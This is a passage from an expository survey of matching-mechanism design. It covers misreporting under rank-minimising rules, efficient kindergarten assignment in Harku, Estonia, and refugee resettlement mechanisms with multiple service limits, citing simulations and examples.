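Olberg and Seuken ran both rules on the families' true rankings. That is reasonable for the queue, but under the rank value rule a family can sometimes do better by lying. To show this, they rely on Featherstone's argument, which uses four agents and four places with one seat each. The version below fills in the ends of some rankings.

| Agent | True ranking |
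|---|---|
| 1 | A, D, B, C |
| 2 | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, D, A |
| 4 | C, A, B, D |

Somebody has to take D. If everyone is honest, the planner gives it to agent 1, who ranks it second, and the other three get their first choices. Now suppose agent 1 claims to rank the places A, B, C, D. Agent 1 then appears to rank D last, while agent 2 ranks it third, so for any strictly falling rank values the planner gives A to agent 1 and D to agent 2. Agent 1 gains by exaggerating how bad D is. The same lie works under a floor low enough to allow both matchings.

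Under a tighter floor, exaggerating can leave an agent worse off. In the two-agent example with rank values of 1, 0.8 and 0, agent 1 gets their second choice, B, but would prefer A. If they falsely rank C second and B last, the planner sends agent 1 to C and agent 2 to A, for an apparent total value of 1.8, and agent 1 ends up in their true last choice. To foresee this, agent 1 would have to know the scores and agent 2's ranking. Olberg and Seuken argue that refugee families would rarely know this, but they leave open whether families could exploit the rule in practice.

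For rules without a floor, Featherstone proves that an agent who must rank every place, and has no information that distinguishes one from another, does best by ranking them honestly. Teach for America, which sends new graduates to teach in struggling American schools, began using a rank value rule in 2011. Its staff weren't worried about lying, because applicants apply only once, live far apart and know little about which regions are popular. Families in Switzerland may know more. A French speaker who has heard that Geneva is popular can already tell the cantons apart, and may guess where their predicted chances are good.

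Troyan (2022), in *Non-Obvious Manipulability of the Rank-Minimizing Mechanism*, shows that no lie is obviously profitable when the planner minimises the average rank without a floor. A lie is obviously profitable if its best possible result is better than honesty's best, or if its worst possible result is better than honesty's worst. The proof assumes that the rule may return any of the matchings that tie for the best average rank.

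But a less obvious lie may also work. In *Strategic Manipulation of Preferences in the Rank Minimization Mechanism*, Tasnim, Weesie and colleagues (2025) tested a tactic that requires knowing only which places are popular. An agent ranks her real favourites first and fills the rest of her list with other popular places, which the planner is unlikely to give her. In simulated markets and with the rankings of 7,500 Amsterdam pupils, agents who used this tactic always had a better average rank than honest ones. In most cases, the average rank across all agents was still better than under a random queue. It was worse only in competitive markets where more than half the agents used the tactic to get their first choice or one of their top two.

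This shifts some of the harm from misreporting onto honest people, which would be awkward for a government trying to treat refugees equally. Families with contacts already in Switzerland could find out which cantons are popular, while others would have to guess. A minimum employment level makes the tactic riskier, because the planner might send a family to a popular canton that it listed only as filler if the family scores well there.

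Families can also misreport their preferences by shortening their lists. Under the rank value rule, Olberg and Seuken assign zero value to placing a family in a canton it didn't list. If a family lists only its favourite, the planner therefore sees no value in granting its second choice, which makes granting the favourite relatively more attractive. Featherstone finds that shortening a list can benefit even agents who can't tell the places apart, in a setting where people may remain unplaced and the planner counts this as the worst result. A Swiss family that tried it would risk being sent to any canton.

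*Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026) reports the first laboratory test of a rule that minimises the average rank. Parents competed in groups of 18 for seats at seven schools and earned £55 if they got their top choice. Only 23 percent reported their preferences honestly under this rule, about the same as the 26 percent under deferred acceptance, which is strategy-proof. About 6 percent of misreports under the rank-minimising rule helped the parent who made them, and none did under deferred acceptance. Misreports also changed the result more often under the rank-minimising rule and harmed more of the parents who made them.

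Despite the misreporting, the average rank was 2.35 under the rank-minimising rule and 2.84 under deferred acceptance. Part of this difference arises because the rank-minimising rule ignores the schools' priorities, while deferred acceptance respects them, so the difference overstates what a planner would gain over a random queue. The experiment also had no floor, and the parents played only once. Swiss families would each use the rule once too, but they could learn from families who arrived before them.

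## Kindergarten places in Harku, Estonia: reducing travel without giving up Pareto efficiency

A planner who sets a minimum average outcome follows people's preferences only as far as that target allows. In *Complexity of finding Pareto-efficient allocations of highest welfare*, Biró and Gudmundsson (2020) instead have the planner consider only matchings that are Pareto efficient in the ordinary sense and choose the one that best serves her own aim. They tested this rule on kindergarten places in Harku, an Estonian municipality, with short journeys as the planner's aim.

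A floor guarantees the target but may force an inefficient matching, while picking the efficient matching with the highest average score may miss the target. In the three-agent example, picking the best efficient matching always gives 1A-2B-3C, the only efficient one, although its average score is 33.3. With a floor of 60, the planner must pick 1B-2C-3A, which all three agents like less.

A planner can also use the rule to check whether a floor is compatible with ordinary efficiency. If the best efficient matching falls below the floor, every other efficient matching does too, so any matching that meets the floor is inefficient.

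### Six ways to assign 152 children

In 2016, 152 children in Harku needed places at seven kindergartens with 155 seats in total. The data, which include the families' stated rankings and the distance from each home to each kindergarten, come from *Efficiency and fair access in Kindergarten allocation policy design* by Veski, Biró and colleagues (2017). Their recommendations led Harku to adopt a form of deferred acceptance in 2016, with priorities based mainly on siblings and distance.

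School systems often give priority to the children who live nearest. But a priority order doesn't record how much nearer one child lives than another, and a court case from Lund, Sweden, shows why that can matter. One pupil would have walked 2.2 kilometres to the school she preferred, but had to walk 3.2 to the one she got. The last seat at her preferred school went to a boy because he lived closer, although the other school would have added only 250 metres to his walk. The girl's parents argued that she should have the seat because she had more to lose, and two courts agreed. If both pupils want the same school, both assignments are Pareto efficient, but giving her the seat makes their total walking distance 750 metres shorter.

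Biró and Gudmundsson compared six rules on the Harku data. Where a rule needs priorities, the nearest child comes first. These priorities don't depend on siblings, so the results for deferred acceptance are not exactly what Harku's own mechanism would produce.

- The shortest matching minimises the total distance and ignores the rankings.
- The shortest efficient matching minimises the total distance among Pareto-efficient matchings. This is the rule that Biró and Gudmundsson propose.
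- In deferred acceptance, each kindergarten provisionally keeps the nearest of the children who apply.
- In immediate acceptance, every acceptance is final, so a child who applies in a later round can only get a seat that is still free.
- In top trading cycles, children point to kindergartens instead of to each other, and each kindergarten points to the nearest child without a place.
- In deferred acceptance with catchment areas, the planner first works out the shortest matching. Each child then has top priority at the kindergarten where that matching would send her.

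| Rule | First choices | Average rank | Average distance in metres | Blocking families | Children who could gain by trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest matching | 80 | 2.16 | 3,024 | 45 | 37 |
| Shortest efficient matching | 106 | 1.74 | 3,171 | 26 | 0 |
| Deferred acceptance with catchment areas | 98 | 1.86 | 3,319 | 31 | 14 |
| Deferred acceptance | 102 | 1.82 | 3,398 | 0 | 2 |
| Top trading cycles | 102 | 1.85 | 3,789 | 34 | 0 |
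| Immediate acceptance | 123 | 1.63 | 3,810 | 21 | 0 |

A blocking family has justified envy or prefers a kindergarten with an empty seat. The last column counts children who could trade places to get a kindergarten their family prefers, without making anyone worse off.

### The price of efficiency in metres

Requiring Pareto efficiency adds 147 metres, or about 5 percent, to the average journey and gives 26 more families their first choice. The share of families who get one of their top three choices rises only from 82 to 88 percent, so reporting only that share would have hidden most of the benefit.

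A planner could also start from the shortest matching and let the 37 children trade. Trading would make nobody worse off, whereas some families may lose if the planner switches to the shortest efficient matching. But the trades produce an efficient matching, so its average distance can't be below 3,171 metres.

Giving still more families their first choice adds much more travel. Moving from the shortest matching to the shortest efficient one adds less than 6 metres to the average journey for each extra first choice. Immediate acceptance gives another 17 families their first choice, but adds 38 metres to the average journey for each one. It also gives families a strong reason to misreport their preferences, because a child who applies to a popular kindergarten and is rejected may find her second choice already full. The total of 123 first choices is based on every family reporting its preferences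 truthfully.

Top trading cycles produces long journeys because a child who lives near a popular kindergarten can trade her priority there for a seat at a distant one she prefers. The child who lives near that distant kindergarten then travels in the opposite direction.

A limit on average distance works like a minimum average outcome. If Harku had set one, an efficient matching could have met any limit of 3,171 metres or more. With a limit between 3,024 and 3,171 metres, every matching that met it would have been inefficient.

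Requiring Pareto efficiency adds little travel here, partly because the families also dislike long journeys. They preferred the nearer kindergarten in roughly 81 percent of cases. Biró and Gudmundsson varied how much distance matters to families in simulations with 1,000 pupils and ten schools of 100 seats each, where a pupil's preferences depend on distance, school quality and random personal taste.

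| What matters most to pupils | Extra distance for efficiency | Average rank, shortest matching | Average rank, shortest efficient matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1.2% | 2.12 | 1.93 |
| Quality | 2.6% | 4.37 | 4.10 |
| All three equally | 5.9% | 3.38 | 2.68 |

When pupils care most about school quality, they want the same schools, so few trades would help both sides and most matchings are already close to efficient. Requiring efficiency adds the most travel distance, and most improves how highly pupils rank their assigned schools, when their preferences differ and depend less on where they live.

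Compared with deferred acceptance, the shortest efficient matching saves 227 metres per child in Harku and gives four more families their first choice. The drawback is that it leaves 26 blocking families, most of whom want a kindergarten farther away than the one they got. Even so, a municipality that has promised priority to the nearest child would still break that promise.

A planner in Harku who insists on a stable matching, one with no blocking families, cannot shorten journeys. Deferred acceptance gives the same result whether the children or the kindergartens propose, so only one stable matching exists. Larger districts may not be able to shorten journeys much either. *Should We Relax Stability in Matching Markets?* (Bertsimas and Gao, 2025) cites an experiment with more than 16,000 pupils and 90 schools in which total transport costs differed by at most 0.13 percent between stable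 matchings.

They instead propose limiting total travel while keeping the number of blocking pairs of pupils and schools as low as possible. In a simulation based on Boston's public schools, they cut the average distance by up to 20 percent, with about 5 percent of pairs blocking. Like a floor, their limit guarantees that the target is met. But the planner also tries to place pupils where the schools rank them highly, so she may pass over a change that would benefit some pupils and harm none.

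### When the two aims never conflict

Suppose the planner assigns a value to each possible placement of each agent and wants the highest total. If she always values a placement more when the agent likes it more, every matching with the highest total is Pareto efficient, for the same reason as under the rank value rule. Biró and Gudmundsson call this case aligned interests. In Harku, it would mean that every family preferred the nearer of any two kindergartens.

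The aims are also compatible if the value depends only on who gets a place, not which place they get. A university system might want to admit the applicants with the best grades, whichever programmes they join. Some matchings with the highest total are then inefficient, because two applicants may each prefer the other's programme. The planner can avoid these by adding a bonus, too small to change who gets in, for each step up an applicant's ranking. The matching with the highest adjusted total is efficient and also has the highest original total.

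In both cases, the planner only has to solve a linear assignment problem. The same is true if all agents rank all the places in the same order, even though the aims can then conflict. In that case, an efficient matching must fill the most popular places first, but the planner can choose who gets which place.

### Why the general problem is hard

Without such restrictions, finding the planner's best efficient matching is NP-hard. The argument uses a planner who only wants one particular child to get a place at one particular kindergarten. When rankings are strict, every efficient matching can be produced by having the children choose in turn, in some order. So the planner needs to know whether some order gives the child that place.

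Computer scientists had already shown that this question is NP-hard, even when there are as many seats as children and every family ranks every kindergarten. 152 children can be ordered in about 10²⁶⁷ ways. An approximate answer would not help this planner, because the child either gets the place or doesn't.

The constrained priority mechanism avoids this difficulty because it only has to find a matching that is efficient within the limits, not the best such matching. Caragiannis and Rathi's result that some queue reaches the highest total value doesn't help here, because it requires the planner's values to agree with the agents' rankings.

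### Using prices to test efficiency

Biró and Gudmundsson express efficiency as a set of linear constraints, so standard software can search for the best efficient matching. They do this by giving each place a price. Nobody pays these prices; they only show that no beneficial trade is possible.

If each place has one seat, a matching is Pareto efficient exactly when there are prices that meet three conditions:

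- An empty place has a price of zero.
- Any place that an agent likes better than her own has a higher price than her own.
- Any place that she likes equally well has a price at least as high as her own.

Such prices rule out beneficial trades. If a group of agents could gain by passing their places round in a circle, each would like the place she received at least as much as her own, and at least one would like it more. The price would then never fall on the way round the circle and would rise at least once, which is impossible because the circle ends at the place where it started. Empty places need a price of zero to rule out beneficial moves into them, since an agent who preferred an empty place would have to hold a place with a price below zero.

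Conversely, if no such trade exists, the planner can order the places so that every agent who wants to move would have to move up. She can then use each place's position in that order as its price.

The three-agent example illustrates the test. In 1B-2C-3A, agent 1 holds B and prefers A, so A must cost more than B. Agent 3 holds A and prefers B, so B must cost more than A. No prices can satisfy both conditions, so the matching is inefficient. In 1A-2B-3C, nobody prefers another place, so all three prices can be zero and the matching is efficient.

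In the computer program, xᵢₐ is 1 if agent i gets place a and 0 otherwise. Let sₐᵦ be 1 if the agent at place a strictly prefers place b. This is the sum of xᵢₐ over all the agents who prefer b to a, so it is linear. With m places and whole-number prices between 0 and m, the second condition becomes

(1 − sₐᵦ)(m + 1) + pᵦ ≥ pₐ + 1.

If sₐᵦ is 1, this requires pᵦ to be at least pₐ + 1. If sₐᵦ is 0, the left side is at least m + 1 and the constraint always holds. For kindergartens with several seats, sₐᵦ instead indicates whether any child at a prefers b. The program for Harku had more than 1,000 variables and constraints, and free software solved it within seconds.

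### Fractions and lotteries

Van Rossum and Dollevoet (2025) prove in *Pareto-Optimal Linear Programming* that finding the planner's best efficient solution remains NP-hard even when assignments can be fractional. A fractional assignment might give a child a half chance of a place at each of two kindergartens. Allowing fractions makes many other hard whole-number problems easy.

Their proof depends on a result about lotteries. An efficient outcome can be worse for everyone than a lottery over other outcomes. Suppose two people can get payoffs of (5, 1), (2, 2) or (1, 5). All three are efficient, but a coin toss between (5, 1) and (1, 5) gives each person 3 on average, so both prefer it to (2, 2). Van Rossum and Dollevoet show that this can't happen when capacities are the only limits on a matching.

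With strict rankings, the reason is the same as for choosing in turn. The first agent in the queue that produces the matching gets her favourite place, so a lottery is as good for her only if it always gives her that place. The same then holds for each later agent.

This argument fails under a floor because some constrained efficient matchings don't come from any queue. In the earlier example with two agents and a floor of 0.45, the compromise 1B-2C gives both agents their second choice. If first, second and third choices are worth 10, 3 and 1, a coin toss between the two matchings that a queue can produce is worth an average of 5.5 to each agent, so both would prefer it to the compromise, which is worth 3. Either result of the toss meets the floor.

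Van Rossum and Dollevoet also propose a different way to search. An outcome is efficient, with fractions allowed, exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of the agents' payoffs in which every weight is positive. A computer can therefore search for an assignment and a set of weights together. But even with only ten agents, one weight may need to be 9⁹, or about 390 million, times as large as another. The researchers limited the weights to keep the calculation manageable, so their method can miss the best solution.

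They compared the new program with Biró and Gudmundsson's on random problems with 10 to 100 agents and up to ten times as many objects. The older program was usually at least as good, although the new one did better on some problems with many objects. With 50 or more agents, neither program could prove within ten minutes that it had found the best solution.

Harku has 152 children but only seven kindergartens, so it needs only seven prices, whereas the random problems have a separate price for every object. The planner and the families in Harku mostly want the same thing, while van Rossum and Dollevoet drew the values in the random problems independently. Both differences probably make the Harku problem easier.

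### Getting a first choice by listing an unpopular kindergarten

The shortest efficient matching depends on the rankings that families report, and families can gain by lying. Take two children who both rank three kindergartens in the order A, B, C. Each kindergarten has one seat, and the planner would rather fill B than C. If both families are honest, one child gets A and the other gets B, and the planner doesn't mind which child gets which seat. Suppose she gives A to child 1.

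Now suppose child 2's family falsely claims to prefer C to B. The planner can no longer give child 2 the seat at B, because C is free and child 2 appears to prefer it. If child 1 keeps A, child 2 has to go to C and B stays empty. The planner can fill B only by giving it to child 1 and A to child 2, so she does, and child 2 gets their real first choice.

The same approach works in Harku, where one unpopular kindergarten never fills its seats. An efficient matching can't send a child to a kindergarten her family ranks below this one, because she could take one of its free seats instead. If a family ranks the unpopular kindergarten second, the planner can therefore send the child only there or to the family's first choice. If the first choice is nearby and the unpopular kindergarten is far away, the planner will tend to pick the first choice.

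When all families report honestly, 46 miss their first choice. Biró and Gudmundsson changed one of these families' lists at a time and found that more than half could get their first choice by misreporting. For some of the others, misreporting backfired and the child ended up at the unpopular kindergarten. If many families tried it at once, more would presumably fail because they would be competing for the same seats.

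This tactic is easier than the ones Swiss families could use under the rank value rule. Parents only need to know which kindergarten had empty seats last year and roughly how far away it is. The rule therefore achieves 106 first choices and an average of 3,171 metres when families are honest, and Harku might not see the same results for long.

Deferred acceptance with catchment areas avoids the problem. It is strategy-proof as long as the planner sets the catchment areas without looking at the rankings. Compared with the shortest efficient matching, it adds 148 metres to the average journey and gives eight fewer families their first choice. It also saves families some effort, because each child has a guaranteed place at one kindergarten and her family needs to list only those it prefers to that one. In Harku, 80 families would have had nothing to list, and another 30 would have needed to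 list just one kindergarten.

A planner can also look for the best assignment under which no student can expect to gain by misreporting their ranking of schools. In *Optimal Incentive-Compatible Assignments with Endogenous School Priorities*, Echenique and Pereyra (2026) study a planner who chooses the chance of a place at each school for every ranking a student might report. They compare the planner's best choice under this constraint with ordinary deferred acceptance, where each school ranks applicants by its own lottery.

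If every school is selective but gives everyone some chance, ordinary deferred acceptance is the planner's best choice only when she doesn't care about the preferences of the students who fill each school. She can do better if, for example, she wants as many students as possible to get their first choice. Students are strictly better off being honest under deferred acceptance, so she can shift chances slightly towards students who rank a school highly without giving anyone a reason to lie.

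This is encouraging, but it doesn't provide a truthful version of the Harku rule. In the model, the planner knows how much students with a given ranking value each school. Students differ only in their preferences, so the planner can't account for their home addresses separately.

### Efficient matchings can place very different numbers of people

Efficient matchings can differ in distance, and when a planner limits how many people of each type a place may take, they can also differ in how many people get a place. *Assignment Mechanisms under Distributional Constraints* (Ashlagi, Saberi and Shameli, 2018) gives an example with one school of 20 seats and three types of student. The school may take at most 10 students of types 1 and 2 together, and at most 10 of types 1 and 3 together.

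If 10 students of type 1 get in, both limits are full and the other 10 seats stay empty. If 10 students of type 2 and 10 of type 3 get in, every seat is taken. Both matchings are efficient relative to the limits, because nobody else can enter unless someone leaves. With 100 seats and ten such limits, each covering type 1 and one other type, an efficient matching could place either 10 students or 100.

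Letting students choose in queue order can easily lead to the worse result, since 10 students of type 1 at the front will take every seat the limits allow. Ashlagi and colleagues prevent this with a check like the floor test. Before a student takes a school, the planner solves a linear program to check whether she can still place the maximum number of students. In the example, she would refuse every student of type 1, even one at the front of the queue when the school is empty. In effect, each student scores 1 with a place and 0 without one, and the planner sets the floor at the highest total she can reach.

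The linear program allows fractions of students, and sometimes only a fractional solution meets all the limits. Suppose three students of different types must go to two schools, and each school must take one or two students from every pair of types. One of the schools will have at most one student, so it will have nobody from some pair of types. Only splitting every student equally between the schools meets the limits.

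Ashlagi and colleagues therefore let the planner exceed or fall short of each limit by at most the number of types. Their mechanism is strategy-proof and efficient relative to the adjusted limits, provided all students prefer any school to no place. If the groups at each school are nested or don't overlap, and the limits are whole numbers, the planner doesn't have to adjust them.

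## Resettlement localities with limited services: protecting priorities against filling places

In most of the cases so far, each person or family takes up one seat. But refugee families differ in size and in the services they need, and a town that hosts them, called a locality, may run out of places for adults while it still has some for children. A planner who wants to rule out justified envy may then have to leave places empty that some families want and would fit into.

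In *Priority Blockers*, Ehlers and Yenmez give an example based on HIAS data. A locality in Los Angeles has room for three children and three adults. Its priority order starts with a couple, then a family with three children and two adults, then a parent with one child. Once the couple has a place, there is room for three children but only one adult. The family of five no longer fits, but the parent and child do.

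If the locality takes the parent and child, the family of five has justified envy towards them. Turning the parent and child away removes the envy, but the family of five still wouldn't fit. Ehlers and Yenmez call such a family a priority blocker. There are no priority blockers when everyone takes up one seat, because if the next applicant doesn't fit, nobody does.

Delacrétaz, Kominers and Teytelboym (2019) argued in *Matching Mechanisms for Refugee Resettlement* that American localities, which did not rank families at the time, should have a say. Localities host refugees voluntarily and may be more willing to continue if their wishes count. A planner can also use priorities to pursue an outcome, for example by having each locality rank families by their predicted employment there. This favours families who would do well in a locality, but it doesn't guarantee any particular average outcome.

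### Knapsack Deferred Acceptance

Ruling out all justified envy can leave much of a locality's capacity unused. In an example from Delacrétaz and colleagues, a locality has 99 units of a common service and one unit of a rare one, such as support for an unusual medical condition. Two families need only the rare service, and 100 others need one unit each of the common one. If the first two families have the highest priority, one gets the rare service and the other can't be placed there. The unplaced family would have justified envy towards any family that used the common service, so all 99 units go unused, even though the unplaced family doesn't need them.

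Delacrétaz and colleagues therefore ask for less. Suppose family f goes to locality ℓ, and let H be the set of families who have higher priority there and like ℓ at least as much as the locality they got. For every service s that f uses, the locality must have enough for f and everyone in H:

needₛ(f) + Σ_{h∈H} needₛ(h) ≤ capacityₛ(ℓ).

A matching is interference-free if it meets this requirement for every placed family. In the example, the family without the rare service no longer prevents others from using the common one.

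Their mechanism, called Knapsack Deferred Acceptance since the 2023 version of the paper, works in rounds. It finds the interference-free matching that every family likes at least as much as any other such matching.

1. Each family applies to its favourite locality among those that have not rejected it.
2. For each service an applicant uses, the locality adds up the needs of that applicant and of all higher-priority families who have ever applied, including those it has rejected. If any total exceeds its capacity, it rejects the applicant for good.
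3. The process ends when a round passes without a rejection.

When a locality considers an applicant, it also counts the higher-priority families it has already rejected, because they may still want to come. This protects their priority but can leave places empty. In Los Angeles, the three families include five adults and the locality has room for three, so it rejects the parent and child.

Another example from Delacrétaz and colleagues has four families and four localities, and the only limit is the number of places.

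| Family | Places needed | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B, A |
| 2 | 2 | A, C, D |
| 3 | 1 | A, B |
| 4 | 1 | A, C |

A has two places and ranks the families in numerical order. B has one place and ranks family 3 above family 1. C has two places and ranks family 4 above family 2. D has room for everyone.

In the first round, family 2 takes both places at A, so families 3 and 4 are rejected. Family 4 goes to C, while family 3 goes to B and displaces family 1. Family 1 then applies to A, where it has the highest priority, and family 2 no longer fits. Family 4 holds one of the two places at C, so family 2 doesn't fit there either and ends up in D. One place at A stays empty, although families 3 and 4 both rank A first.

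All four families would be better off with family 1 in B, family 2 in C, and families 3 and 4 in A. The mechanism can't produce this matching because family 2 would have justified envy at A. Protecting family 2's priority at A therefore leaves that family with its third choice instead of its second.

Family 2 can get C, its second choice, by falsely claiming to like C best. Families 3 and 4 then fill A, family 1 keeps B, and nobody else applies to C. Knapsack Deferred Acceptance is therefore not strategy-proof, although in this case the lie helps everyone.

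If family size is the only limit, a locality that has turned someone away has fewer empty places than the largest family needs. With several services, this bound holds for at least one service in each locality, and more of the others may go unused. Delacrétaz and colleagues think some waste is tolerable because new refugees arrive regularly and can use what is left, but that doesn't help a family that has already had to settle somewhere it likes less.

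### Letting localities skip families

Ehlers and Yenmez propose a mechanism in which localities pass over families who don't fit. They call it greedy because a locality goes down its list and takes every family it can.

1. A family without an offer applies to its favourite locality among those it has not yet tried.
2. The locality reconsiders everyone who has ever applied. It goes down its priority order, makes an offer to each family that fits alongside those it has already chosen, and skips the others.
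3. When no family without an offer has anywhere left to apply, each family takes its favourite among the offers it holds.

A family can hold several offers because a rejection isn't final. Suppose the family of five applies to Los Angeles first and the parent and child apply second. The family of five uses all three places for children, so the parent and child get an offer elsewhere. If the couple then applies to Los Angeles, they push out the family of five, and this makes room for the parent and child. The parent and child now have two offers and can choose Los Angeles.

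In the example with four families, A makes offers to families 1 and 3 and skips family 2 when family 1 applies. Family 3 already has an offer from B but prefers A.

| Mechanism | Family 1 | Family 2 | Family 3 | Family 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack Deferred Acceptance | A (2nd choice) | D (3rd) | B (2nd) | C (2nd) |
| Greedy | A (2nd) | D (3rd) | A (1st) | C (2nd) |
| Greedy, then single moves | B (1st) | C (2nd) | A (1st) | A (1st) |

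### Why no family is worse off

Ehlers and Yenmez prove that every family does at least as well under the greedy mechanism as under Knapsack Deferred Acceptance or any matching without justified envy. This holds whatever order the families apply in.

To see why, take any interference-free matching, such as the result of Knapsack Deferred Acceptance, and call the locality each family gets in it that family's benchmark. Suppose that under the greedy mechanism some family has to apply to a locality it likes less than its benchmark, and consider the first time this happens. The family must already have applied to its benchmark and have no offer from it.

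Up to that point, nobody has applied anywhere worse than their own benchmark, so everyone who has applied to this locality likes it at least as much as their benchmark. Because the benchmark matching is interference-free, the locality has enough of every service the family uses to serve both the family and all the higher-priority applicants. The family therefore fits, whichever of those applicants the locality has chosen, so the locality must have made it an offer, which is a contradiction.

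Every family with a benchmark locality therefore gets that locality or a better one. Families without a benchmark locality can't end up worse off, because having no place is their worst outcome. The same proof applies to every matching without justified envy, since all such matchings are interference-free.

### Remaining envy and empty places

The greedy mechanism still partly protects priorities, because a locality skips a family only when the family wouldn't fit even if the locality withdrew its offers to everyone with lower priority. But the final matching can contain justified envy, as when the parent and child go to Los Angeles and the family of five doesn't.

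It can also be inefficient, because places that families turn down stay empty. In the example with four families, family 3 turns down B, which stays empty even though family 1 ranks it first. If localities cancelled declined offers and chose again, they might withdraw an offer from someone else, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

A safer way is to let families move one at a time into free places they prefer. Family 1 can move to B, family 4 can take family 1's old place at A, and family 2 can then move to C. This produces the better matching described earlier, but family 2's priority at A now counts for less. Family 2 outranks families 3 and 4 and would fit at A if both left.

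Moving one family at a time doesn't always lead to a Pareto-efficient matching. For example, two small families may need to swap places with one large family when none of them could move alone.

### Simulated results for 329 families

Ehlers and Yenmez compared the mechanisms using data on 329 families and 20 localities from HIAS's resettlement work in fiscal year 2017. Each locality ranked families by predicted employment. One version limited only the total number of refugees in each locality, while the other set separate limits for children, adults and seniors.

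To simulate the families' preferences, the researchers gave family f the following utility in locality ℓ:

u(f, ℓ) = δ·V(f, ℓ) + β·Y(ℓ) + γ·E(f, ℓ).

V is the family's predicted employment in the locality, Y is the locality's random appeal, which is the same for every family, and E is the family's random personal taste for the locality. The four specifications use Y alone, E alone, V plus E, and V plus Y. The table shows averages over 100 simulated sets of preferences for each specification, with all three limits in place.

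| | Best matching without justified envy | Knapsack Deferred Acceptance | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families placed | 76.1% | 79.9% | 90.6% |
| Average rank (no place counts as 21st) | 8.33 | 7.66 | 5.53 |
| Predicted employment, share of highest possible | 79.1% | 80.6% | 83.7% |
| Families who could move to a preferred locality without displacing anyone | 50.5% | 48.2% | 11.8% |
| Families with strong envy | 0% | 0% | 51.8% |

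Strong envy is justified envy towards a family whose placement breaks the interference-free requirement.

Under Knapsack Deferred Acceptance, 48 percent of families could move to a preferred locality without displacing anyone, or 41 percent if total numbers are the only limit. They couldn't all move at once, because many want the same free places. With three limits, on average at most 123 of the 329 families could gain without making anyone else worse off. The greedy mechanism achieves about 70 percent of that number.

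Much of the greedy mechanism's improvement in average rank over Knapsack Deferred Acceptance comes from placing more families. About 9 percent of families get no place under the greedy mechanism, compared with a fifth under Knapsack Deferred Acceptance. Among families who get a place, the average rank improves only from about 4.3 to 3.9. HIAS did resettle these families, so an agency using either mechanism would need some other way to place those left without a place.

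The extra placements also explain why total predicted employment rises. But predicted employment per placed family falls by roughly 8 percent, even though no family is worse off by its own ranking. A planner who required a minimum average employment among placed families might therefore reject the greedy result because it places families that the other mechanism leaves out.

The benefits and the envy both depend heavily on how similar the families' preferences are.

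| Simulated preferences | Families better off under greedy | Families with strong envy under greedy | Could move alone, Knapsack | Could move alone, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same ranking for everyone | 33.3% | 83.0% | 69.2% | 23.4% |
| Personal taste | 21.9% | 21.3% | 28.3% | 2.8% |
| Personal taste and employment | 19.0% | 26.7% | 31.9% | 3.8% |
| Shared appeal and employment | 29.5% | 75.9% | 63.5% | 17.3% |

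When families want the same localities, blockers build up there. Skipping these blockers frees more room but also passes over more families with higher priority. The preferences that Acharya and colleagues inferred for refugees in the United States lie between identical rankings and purely personal tastes. If those preferences are realistic, strong envy would probably affect well over a fifth of families.

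It is harder to judge how much this envy harms families. In the two specifications where it is most common, an affected family strongly envies more than seven others on average. But a family can strongly envy another without being able to take its place, as in Los Angeles. Ehlers and Yenmez don't report how many of the envious families could have taken the place of a family they envied. If few could have, protecting their priorities would mostly keep other families out without helping the envious ones.

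When the only limit is on the total number of refugees, the greedy mechanism has much smaller effects. It helps 8 to 12 percent of families and causes strong envy in 7 to 12 percent.

### When families can report truthfully

Under the greedy mechanism, a family can sometimes gain by applying to a locality it doesn't want. Suppose a parent and child would accept only Los Angeles, where a family of five has taken all the places for children. A couple is happy in a second locality, which has room for one family and where the parent and child have higher priority. If the parent and child apply there, they displace the couple, who then go to Los Angeles and displace the family of five. This makes room for the parent and child in Los Angeles.

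Ehlers and Yenmez searched their simulated markets for families that could get a better place by lying about their preferences. They found at least one such family in 10 of the 400 markets with one limit and in 16 of the 400 with three limits. They tested only 20 poorly placed families in each market, and only some of the lies each family could tell, so the true figures may be higher.

Families can safely report the truth if every locality's choices meet two conditions:

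- If a locality chooses a family from a large group of applicants, it also chooses that family from any smaller group that includes it.
- A larger group of applicants never leads the locality to choose fewer families.

If the permitted groups of families form a matroid, both conditions hold for every priority order. The groups form a matroid when each family takes up one seat, but not in Los Angeles, which can take either the couple together with the parent and child, or the family of five alone. The first group contains more families, but neither of them can be added to the family of five.

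If a locality fails either condition, Ehlers and Yenmez can construct a market around it in which someone gains by lying. The market includes one extra locality, which takes a single family. In that market, no strategy-proof mechanism leaves every family at least as well off as the greedy mechanism does. None of the 20 HIAS localities meets the first condition when it ranks families by predicted employment.

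An agency can sometimes solve the problem by changing the priorities. If the only limit is on the total number of people, it can rank families from smallest to largest. Once one family doesn't fit, no later family does either, so there are no blockers. If every locality uses the same order, the greedy mechanism becomes serial dictatorship with the smallest families first, which is strategy-proof and Pareto efficient.

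Compared with employment-based priorities, this order places 3.1 percent more families and improves the average rank from 5.04 to 3.46. But on average, 6.5 fewer families with five or more members get a place, and about 62 percent of these large families get a worse average rank. Total predicted employment falls by 3.6 percent, mainly because families placed under both orders end up in localities where they are less likely to find work.

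Ranking families by size gives no such guarantee when children, adults and seniors have separate limits. A couple needs more adult places than a parent with one child, but fewer child places, so neither family is smaller in every respect.

Delacrétaz and colleagues offer a strategy-proof mechanism that also protects priorities. A locality accepts a family only if so few applicants have higher priority that the family would still fit, whoever those applicants were. Because of this caution, the mechanism places only 44.5 percent of the HIAS families when there are three limits, and 71 percent of families do better under the greedy mechanism. Ehlers and Yenmez note that these figures apply to one particular mechanism, and another strategy-proof one might do better.

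Another approach starts from the matching with the highest predicted employment and lets families trade. Delacrétaz and colleagues prove that when several services are limited, no strategy-proof mechanism can guarantee an improvement whenever a chain of single-family moves would provide one. If family size is the only constraint, such a mechanism exists. It gives the largest family in each locality the first chance to trade, because that family's departure frees the most room.

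An agency willing to ignore the localities' priorities can instead let families choose in turn. Root and Ahn's general result implies that this is strategy-proof and efficient under any of these limits, whatever the order of the queue. A random order would give large families an equal chance of choosing early, but large families near the end would still find it hard to get a place in any locality.

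## Teachers in France: spreading experience across regions against teachers' wishes

Unlike refugee families and new pupils, a teacher who asks for a transfer already has a post. If she can keep it, a planner who wants to spread experienced teachers more evenly has to rely on teachers who are willing to move.

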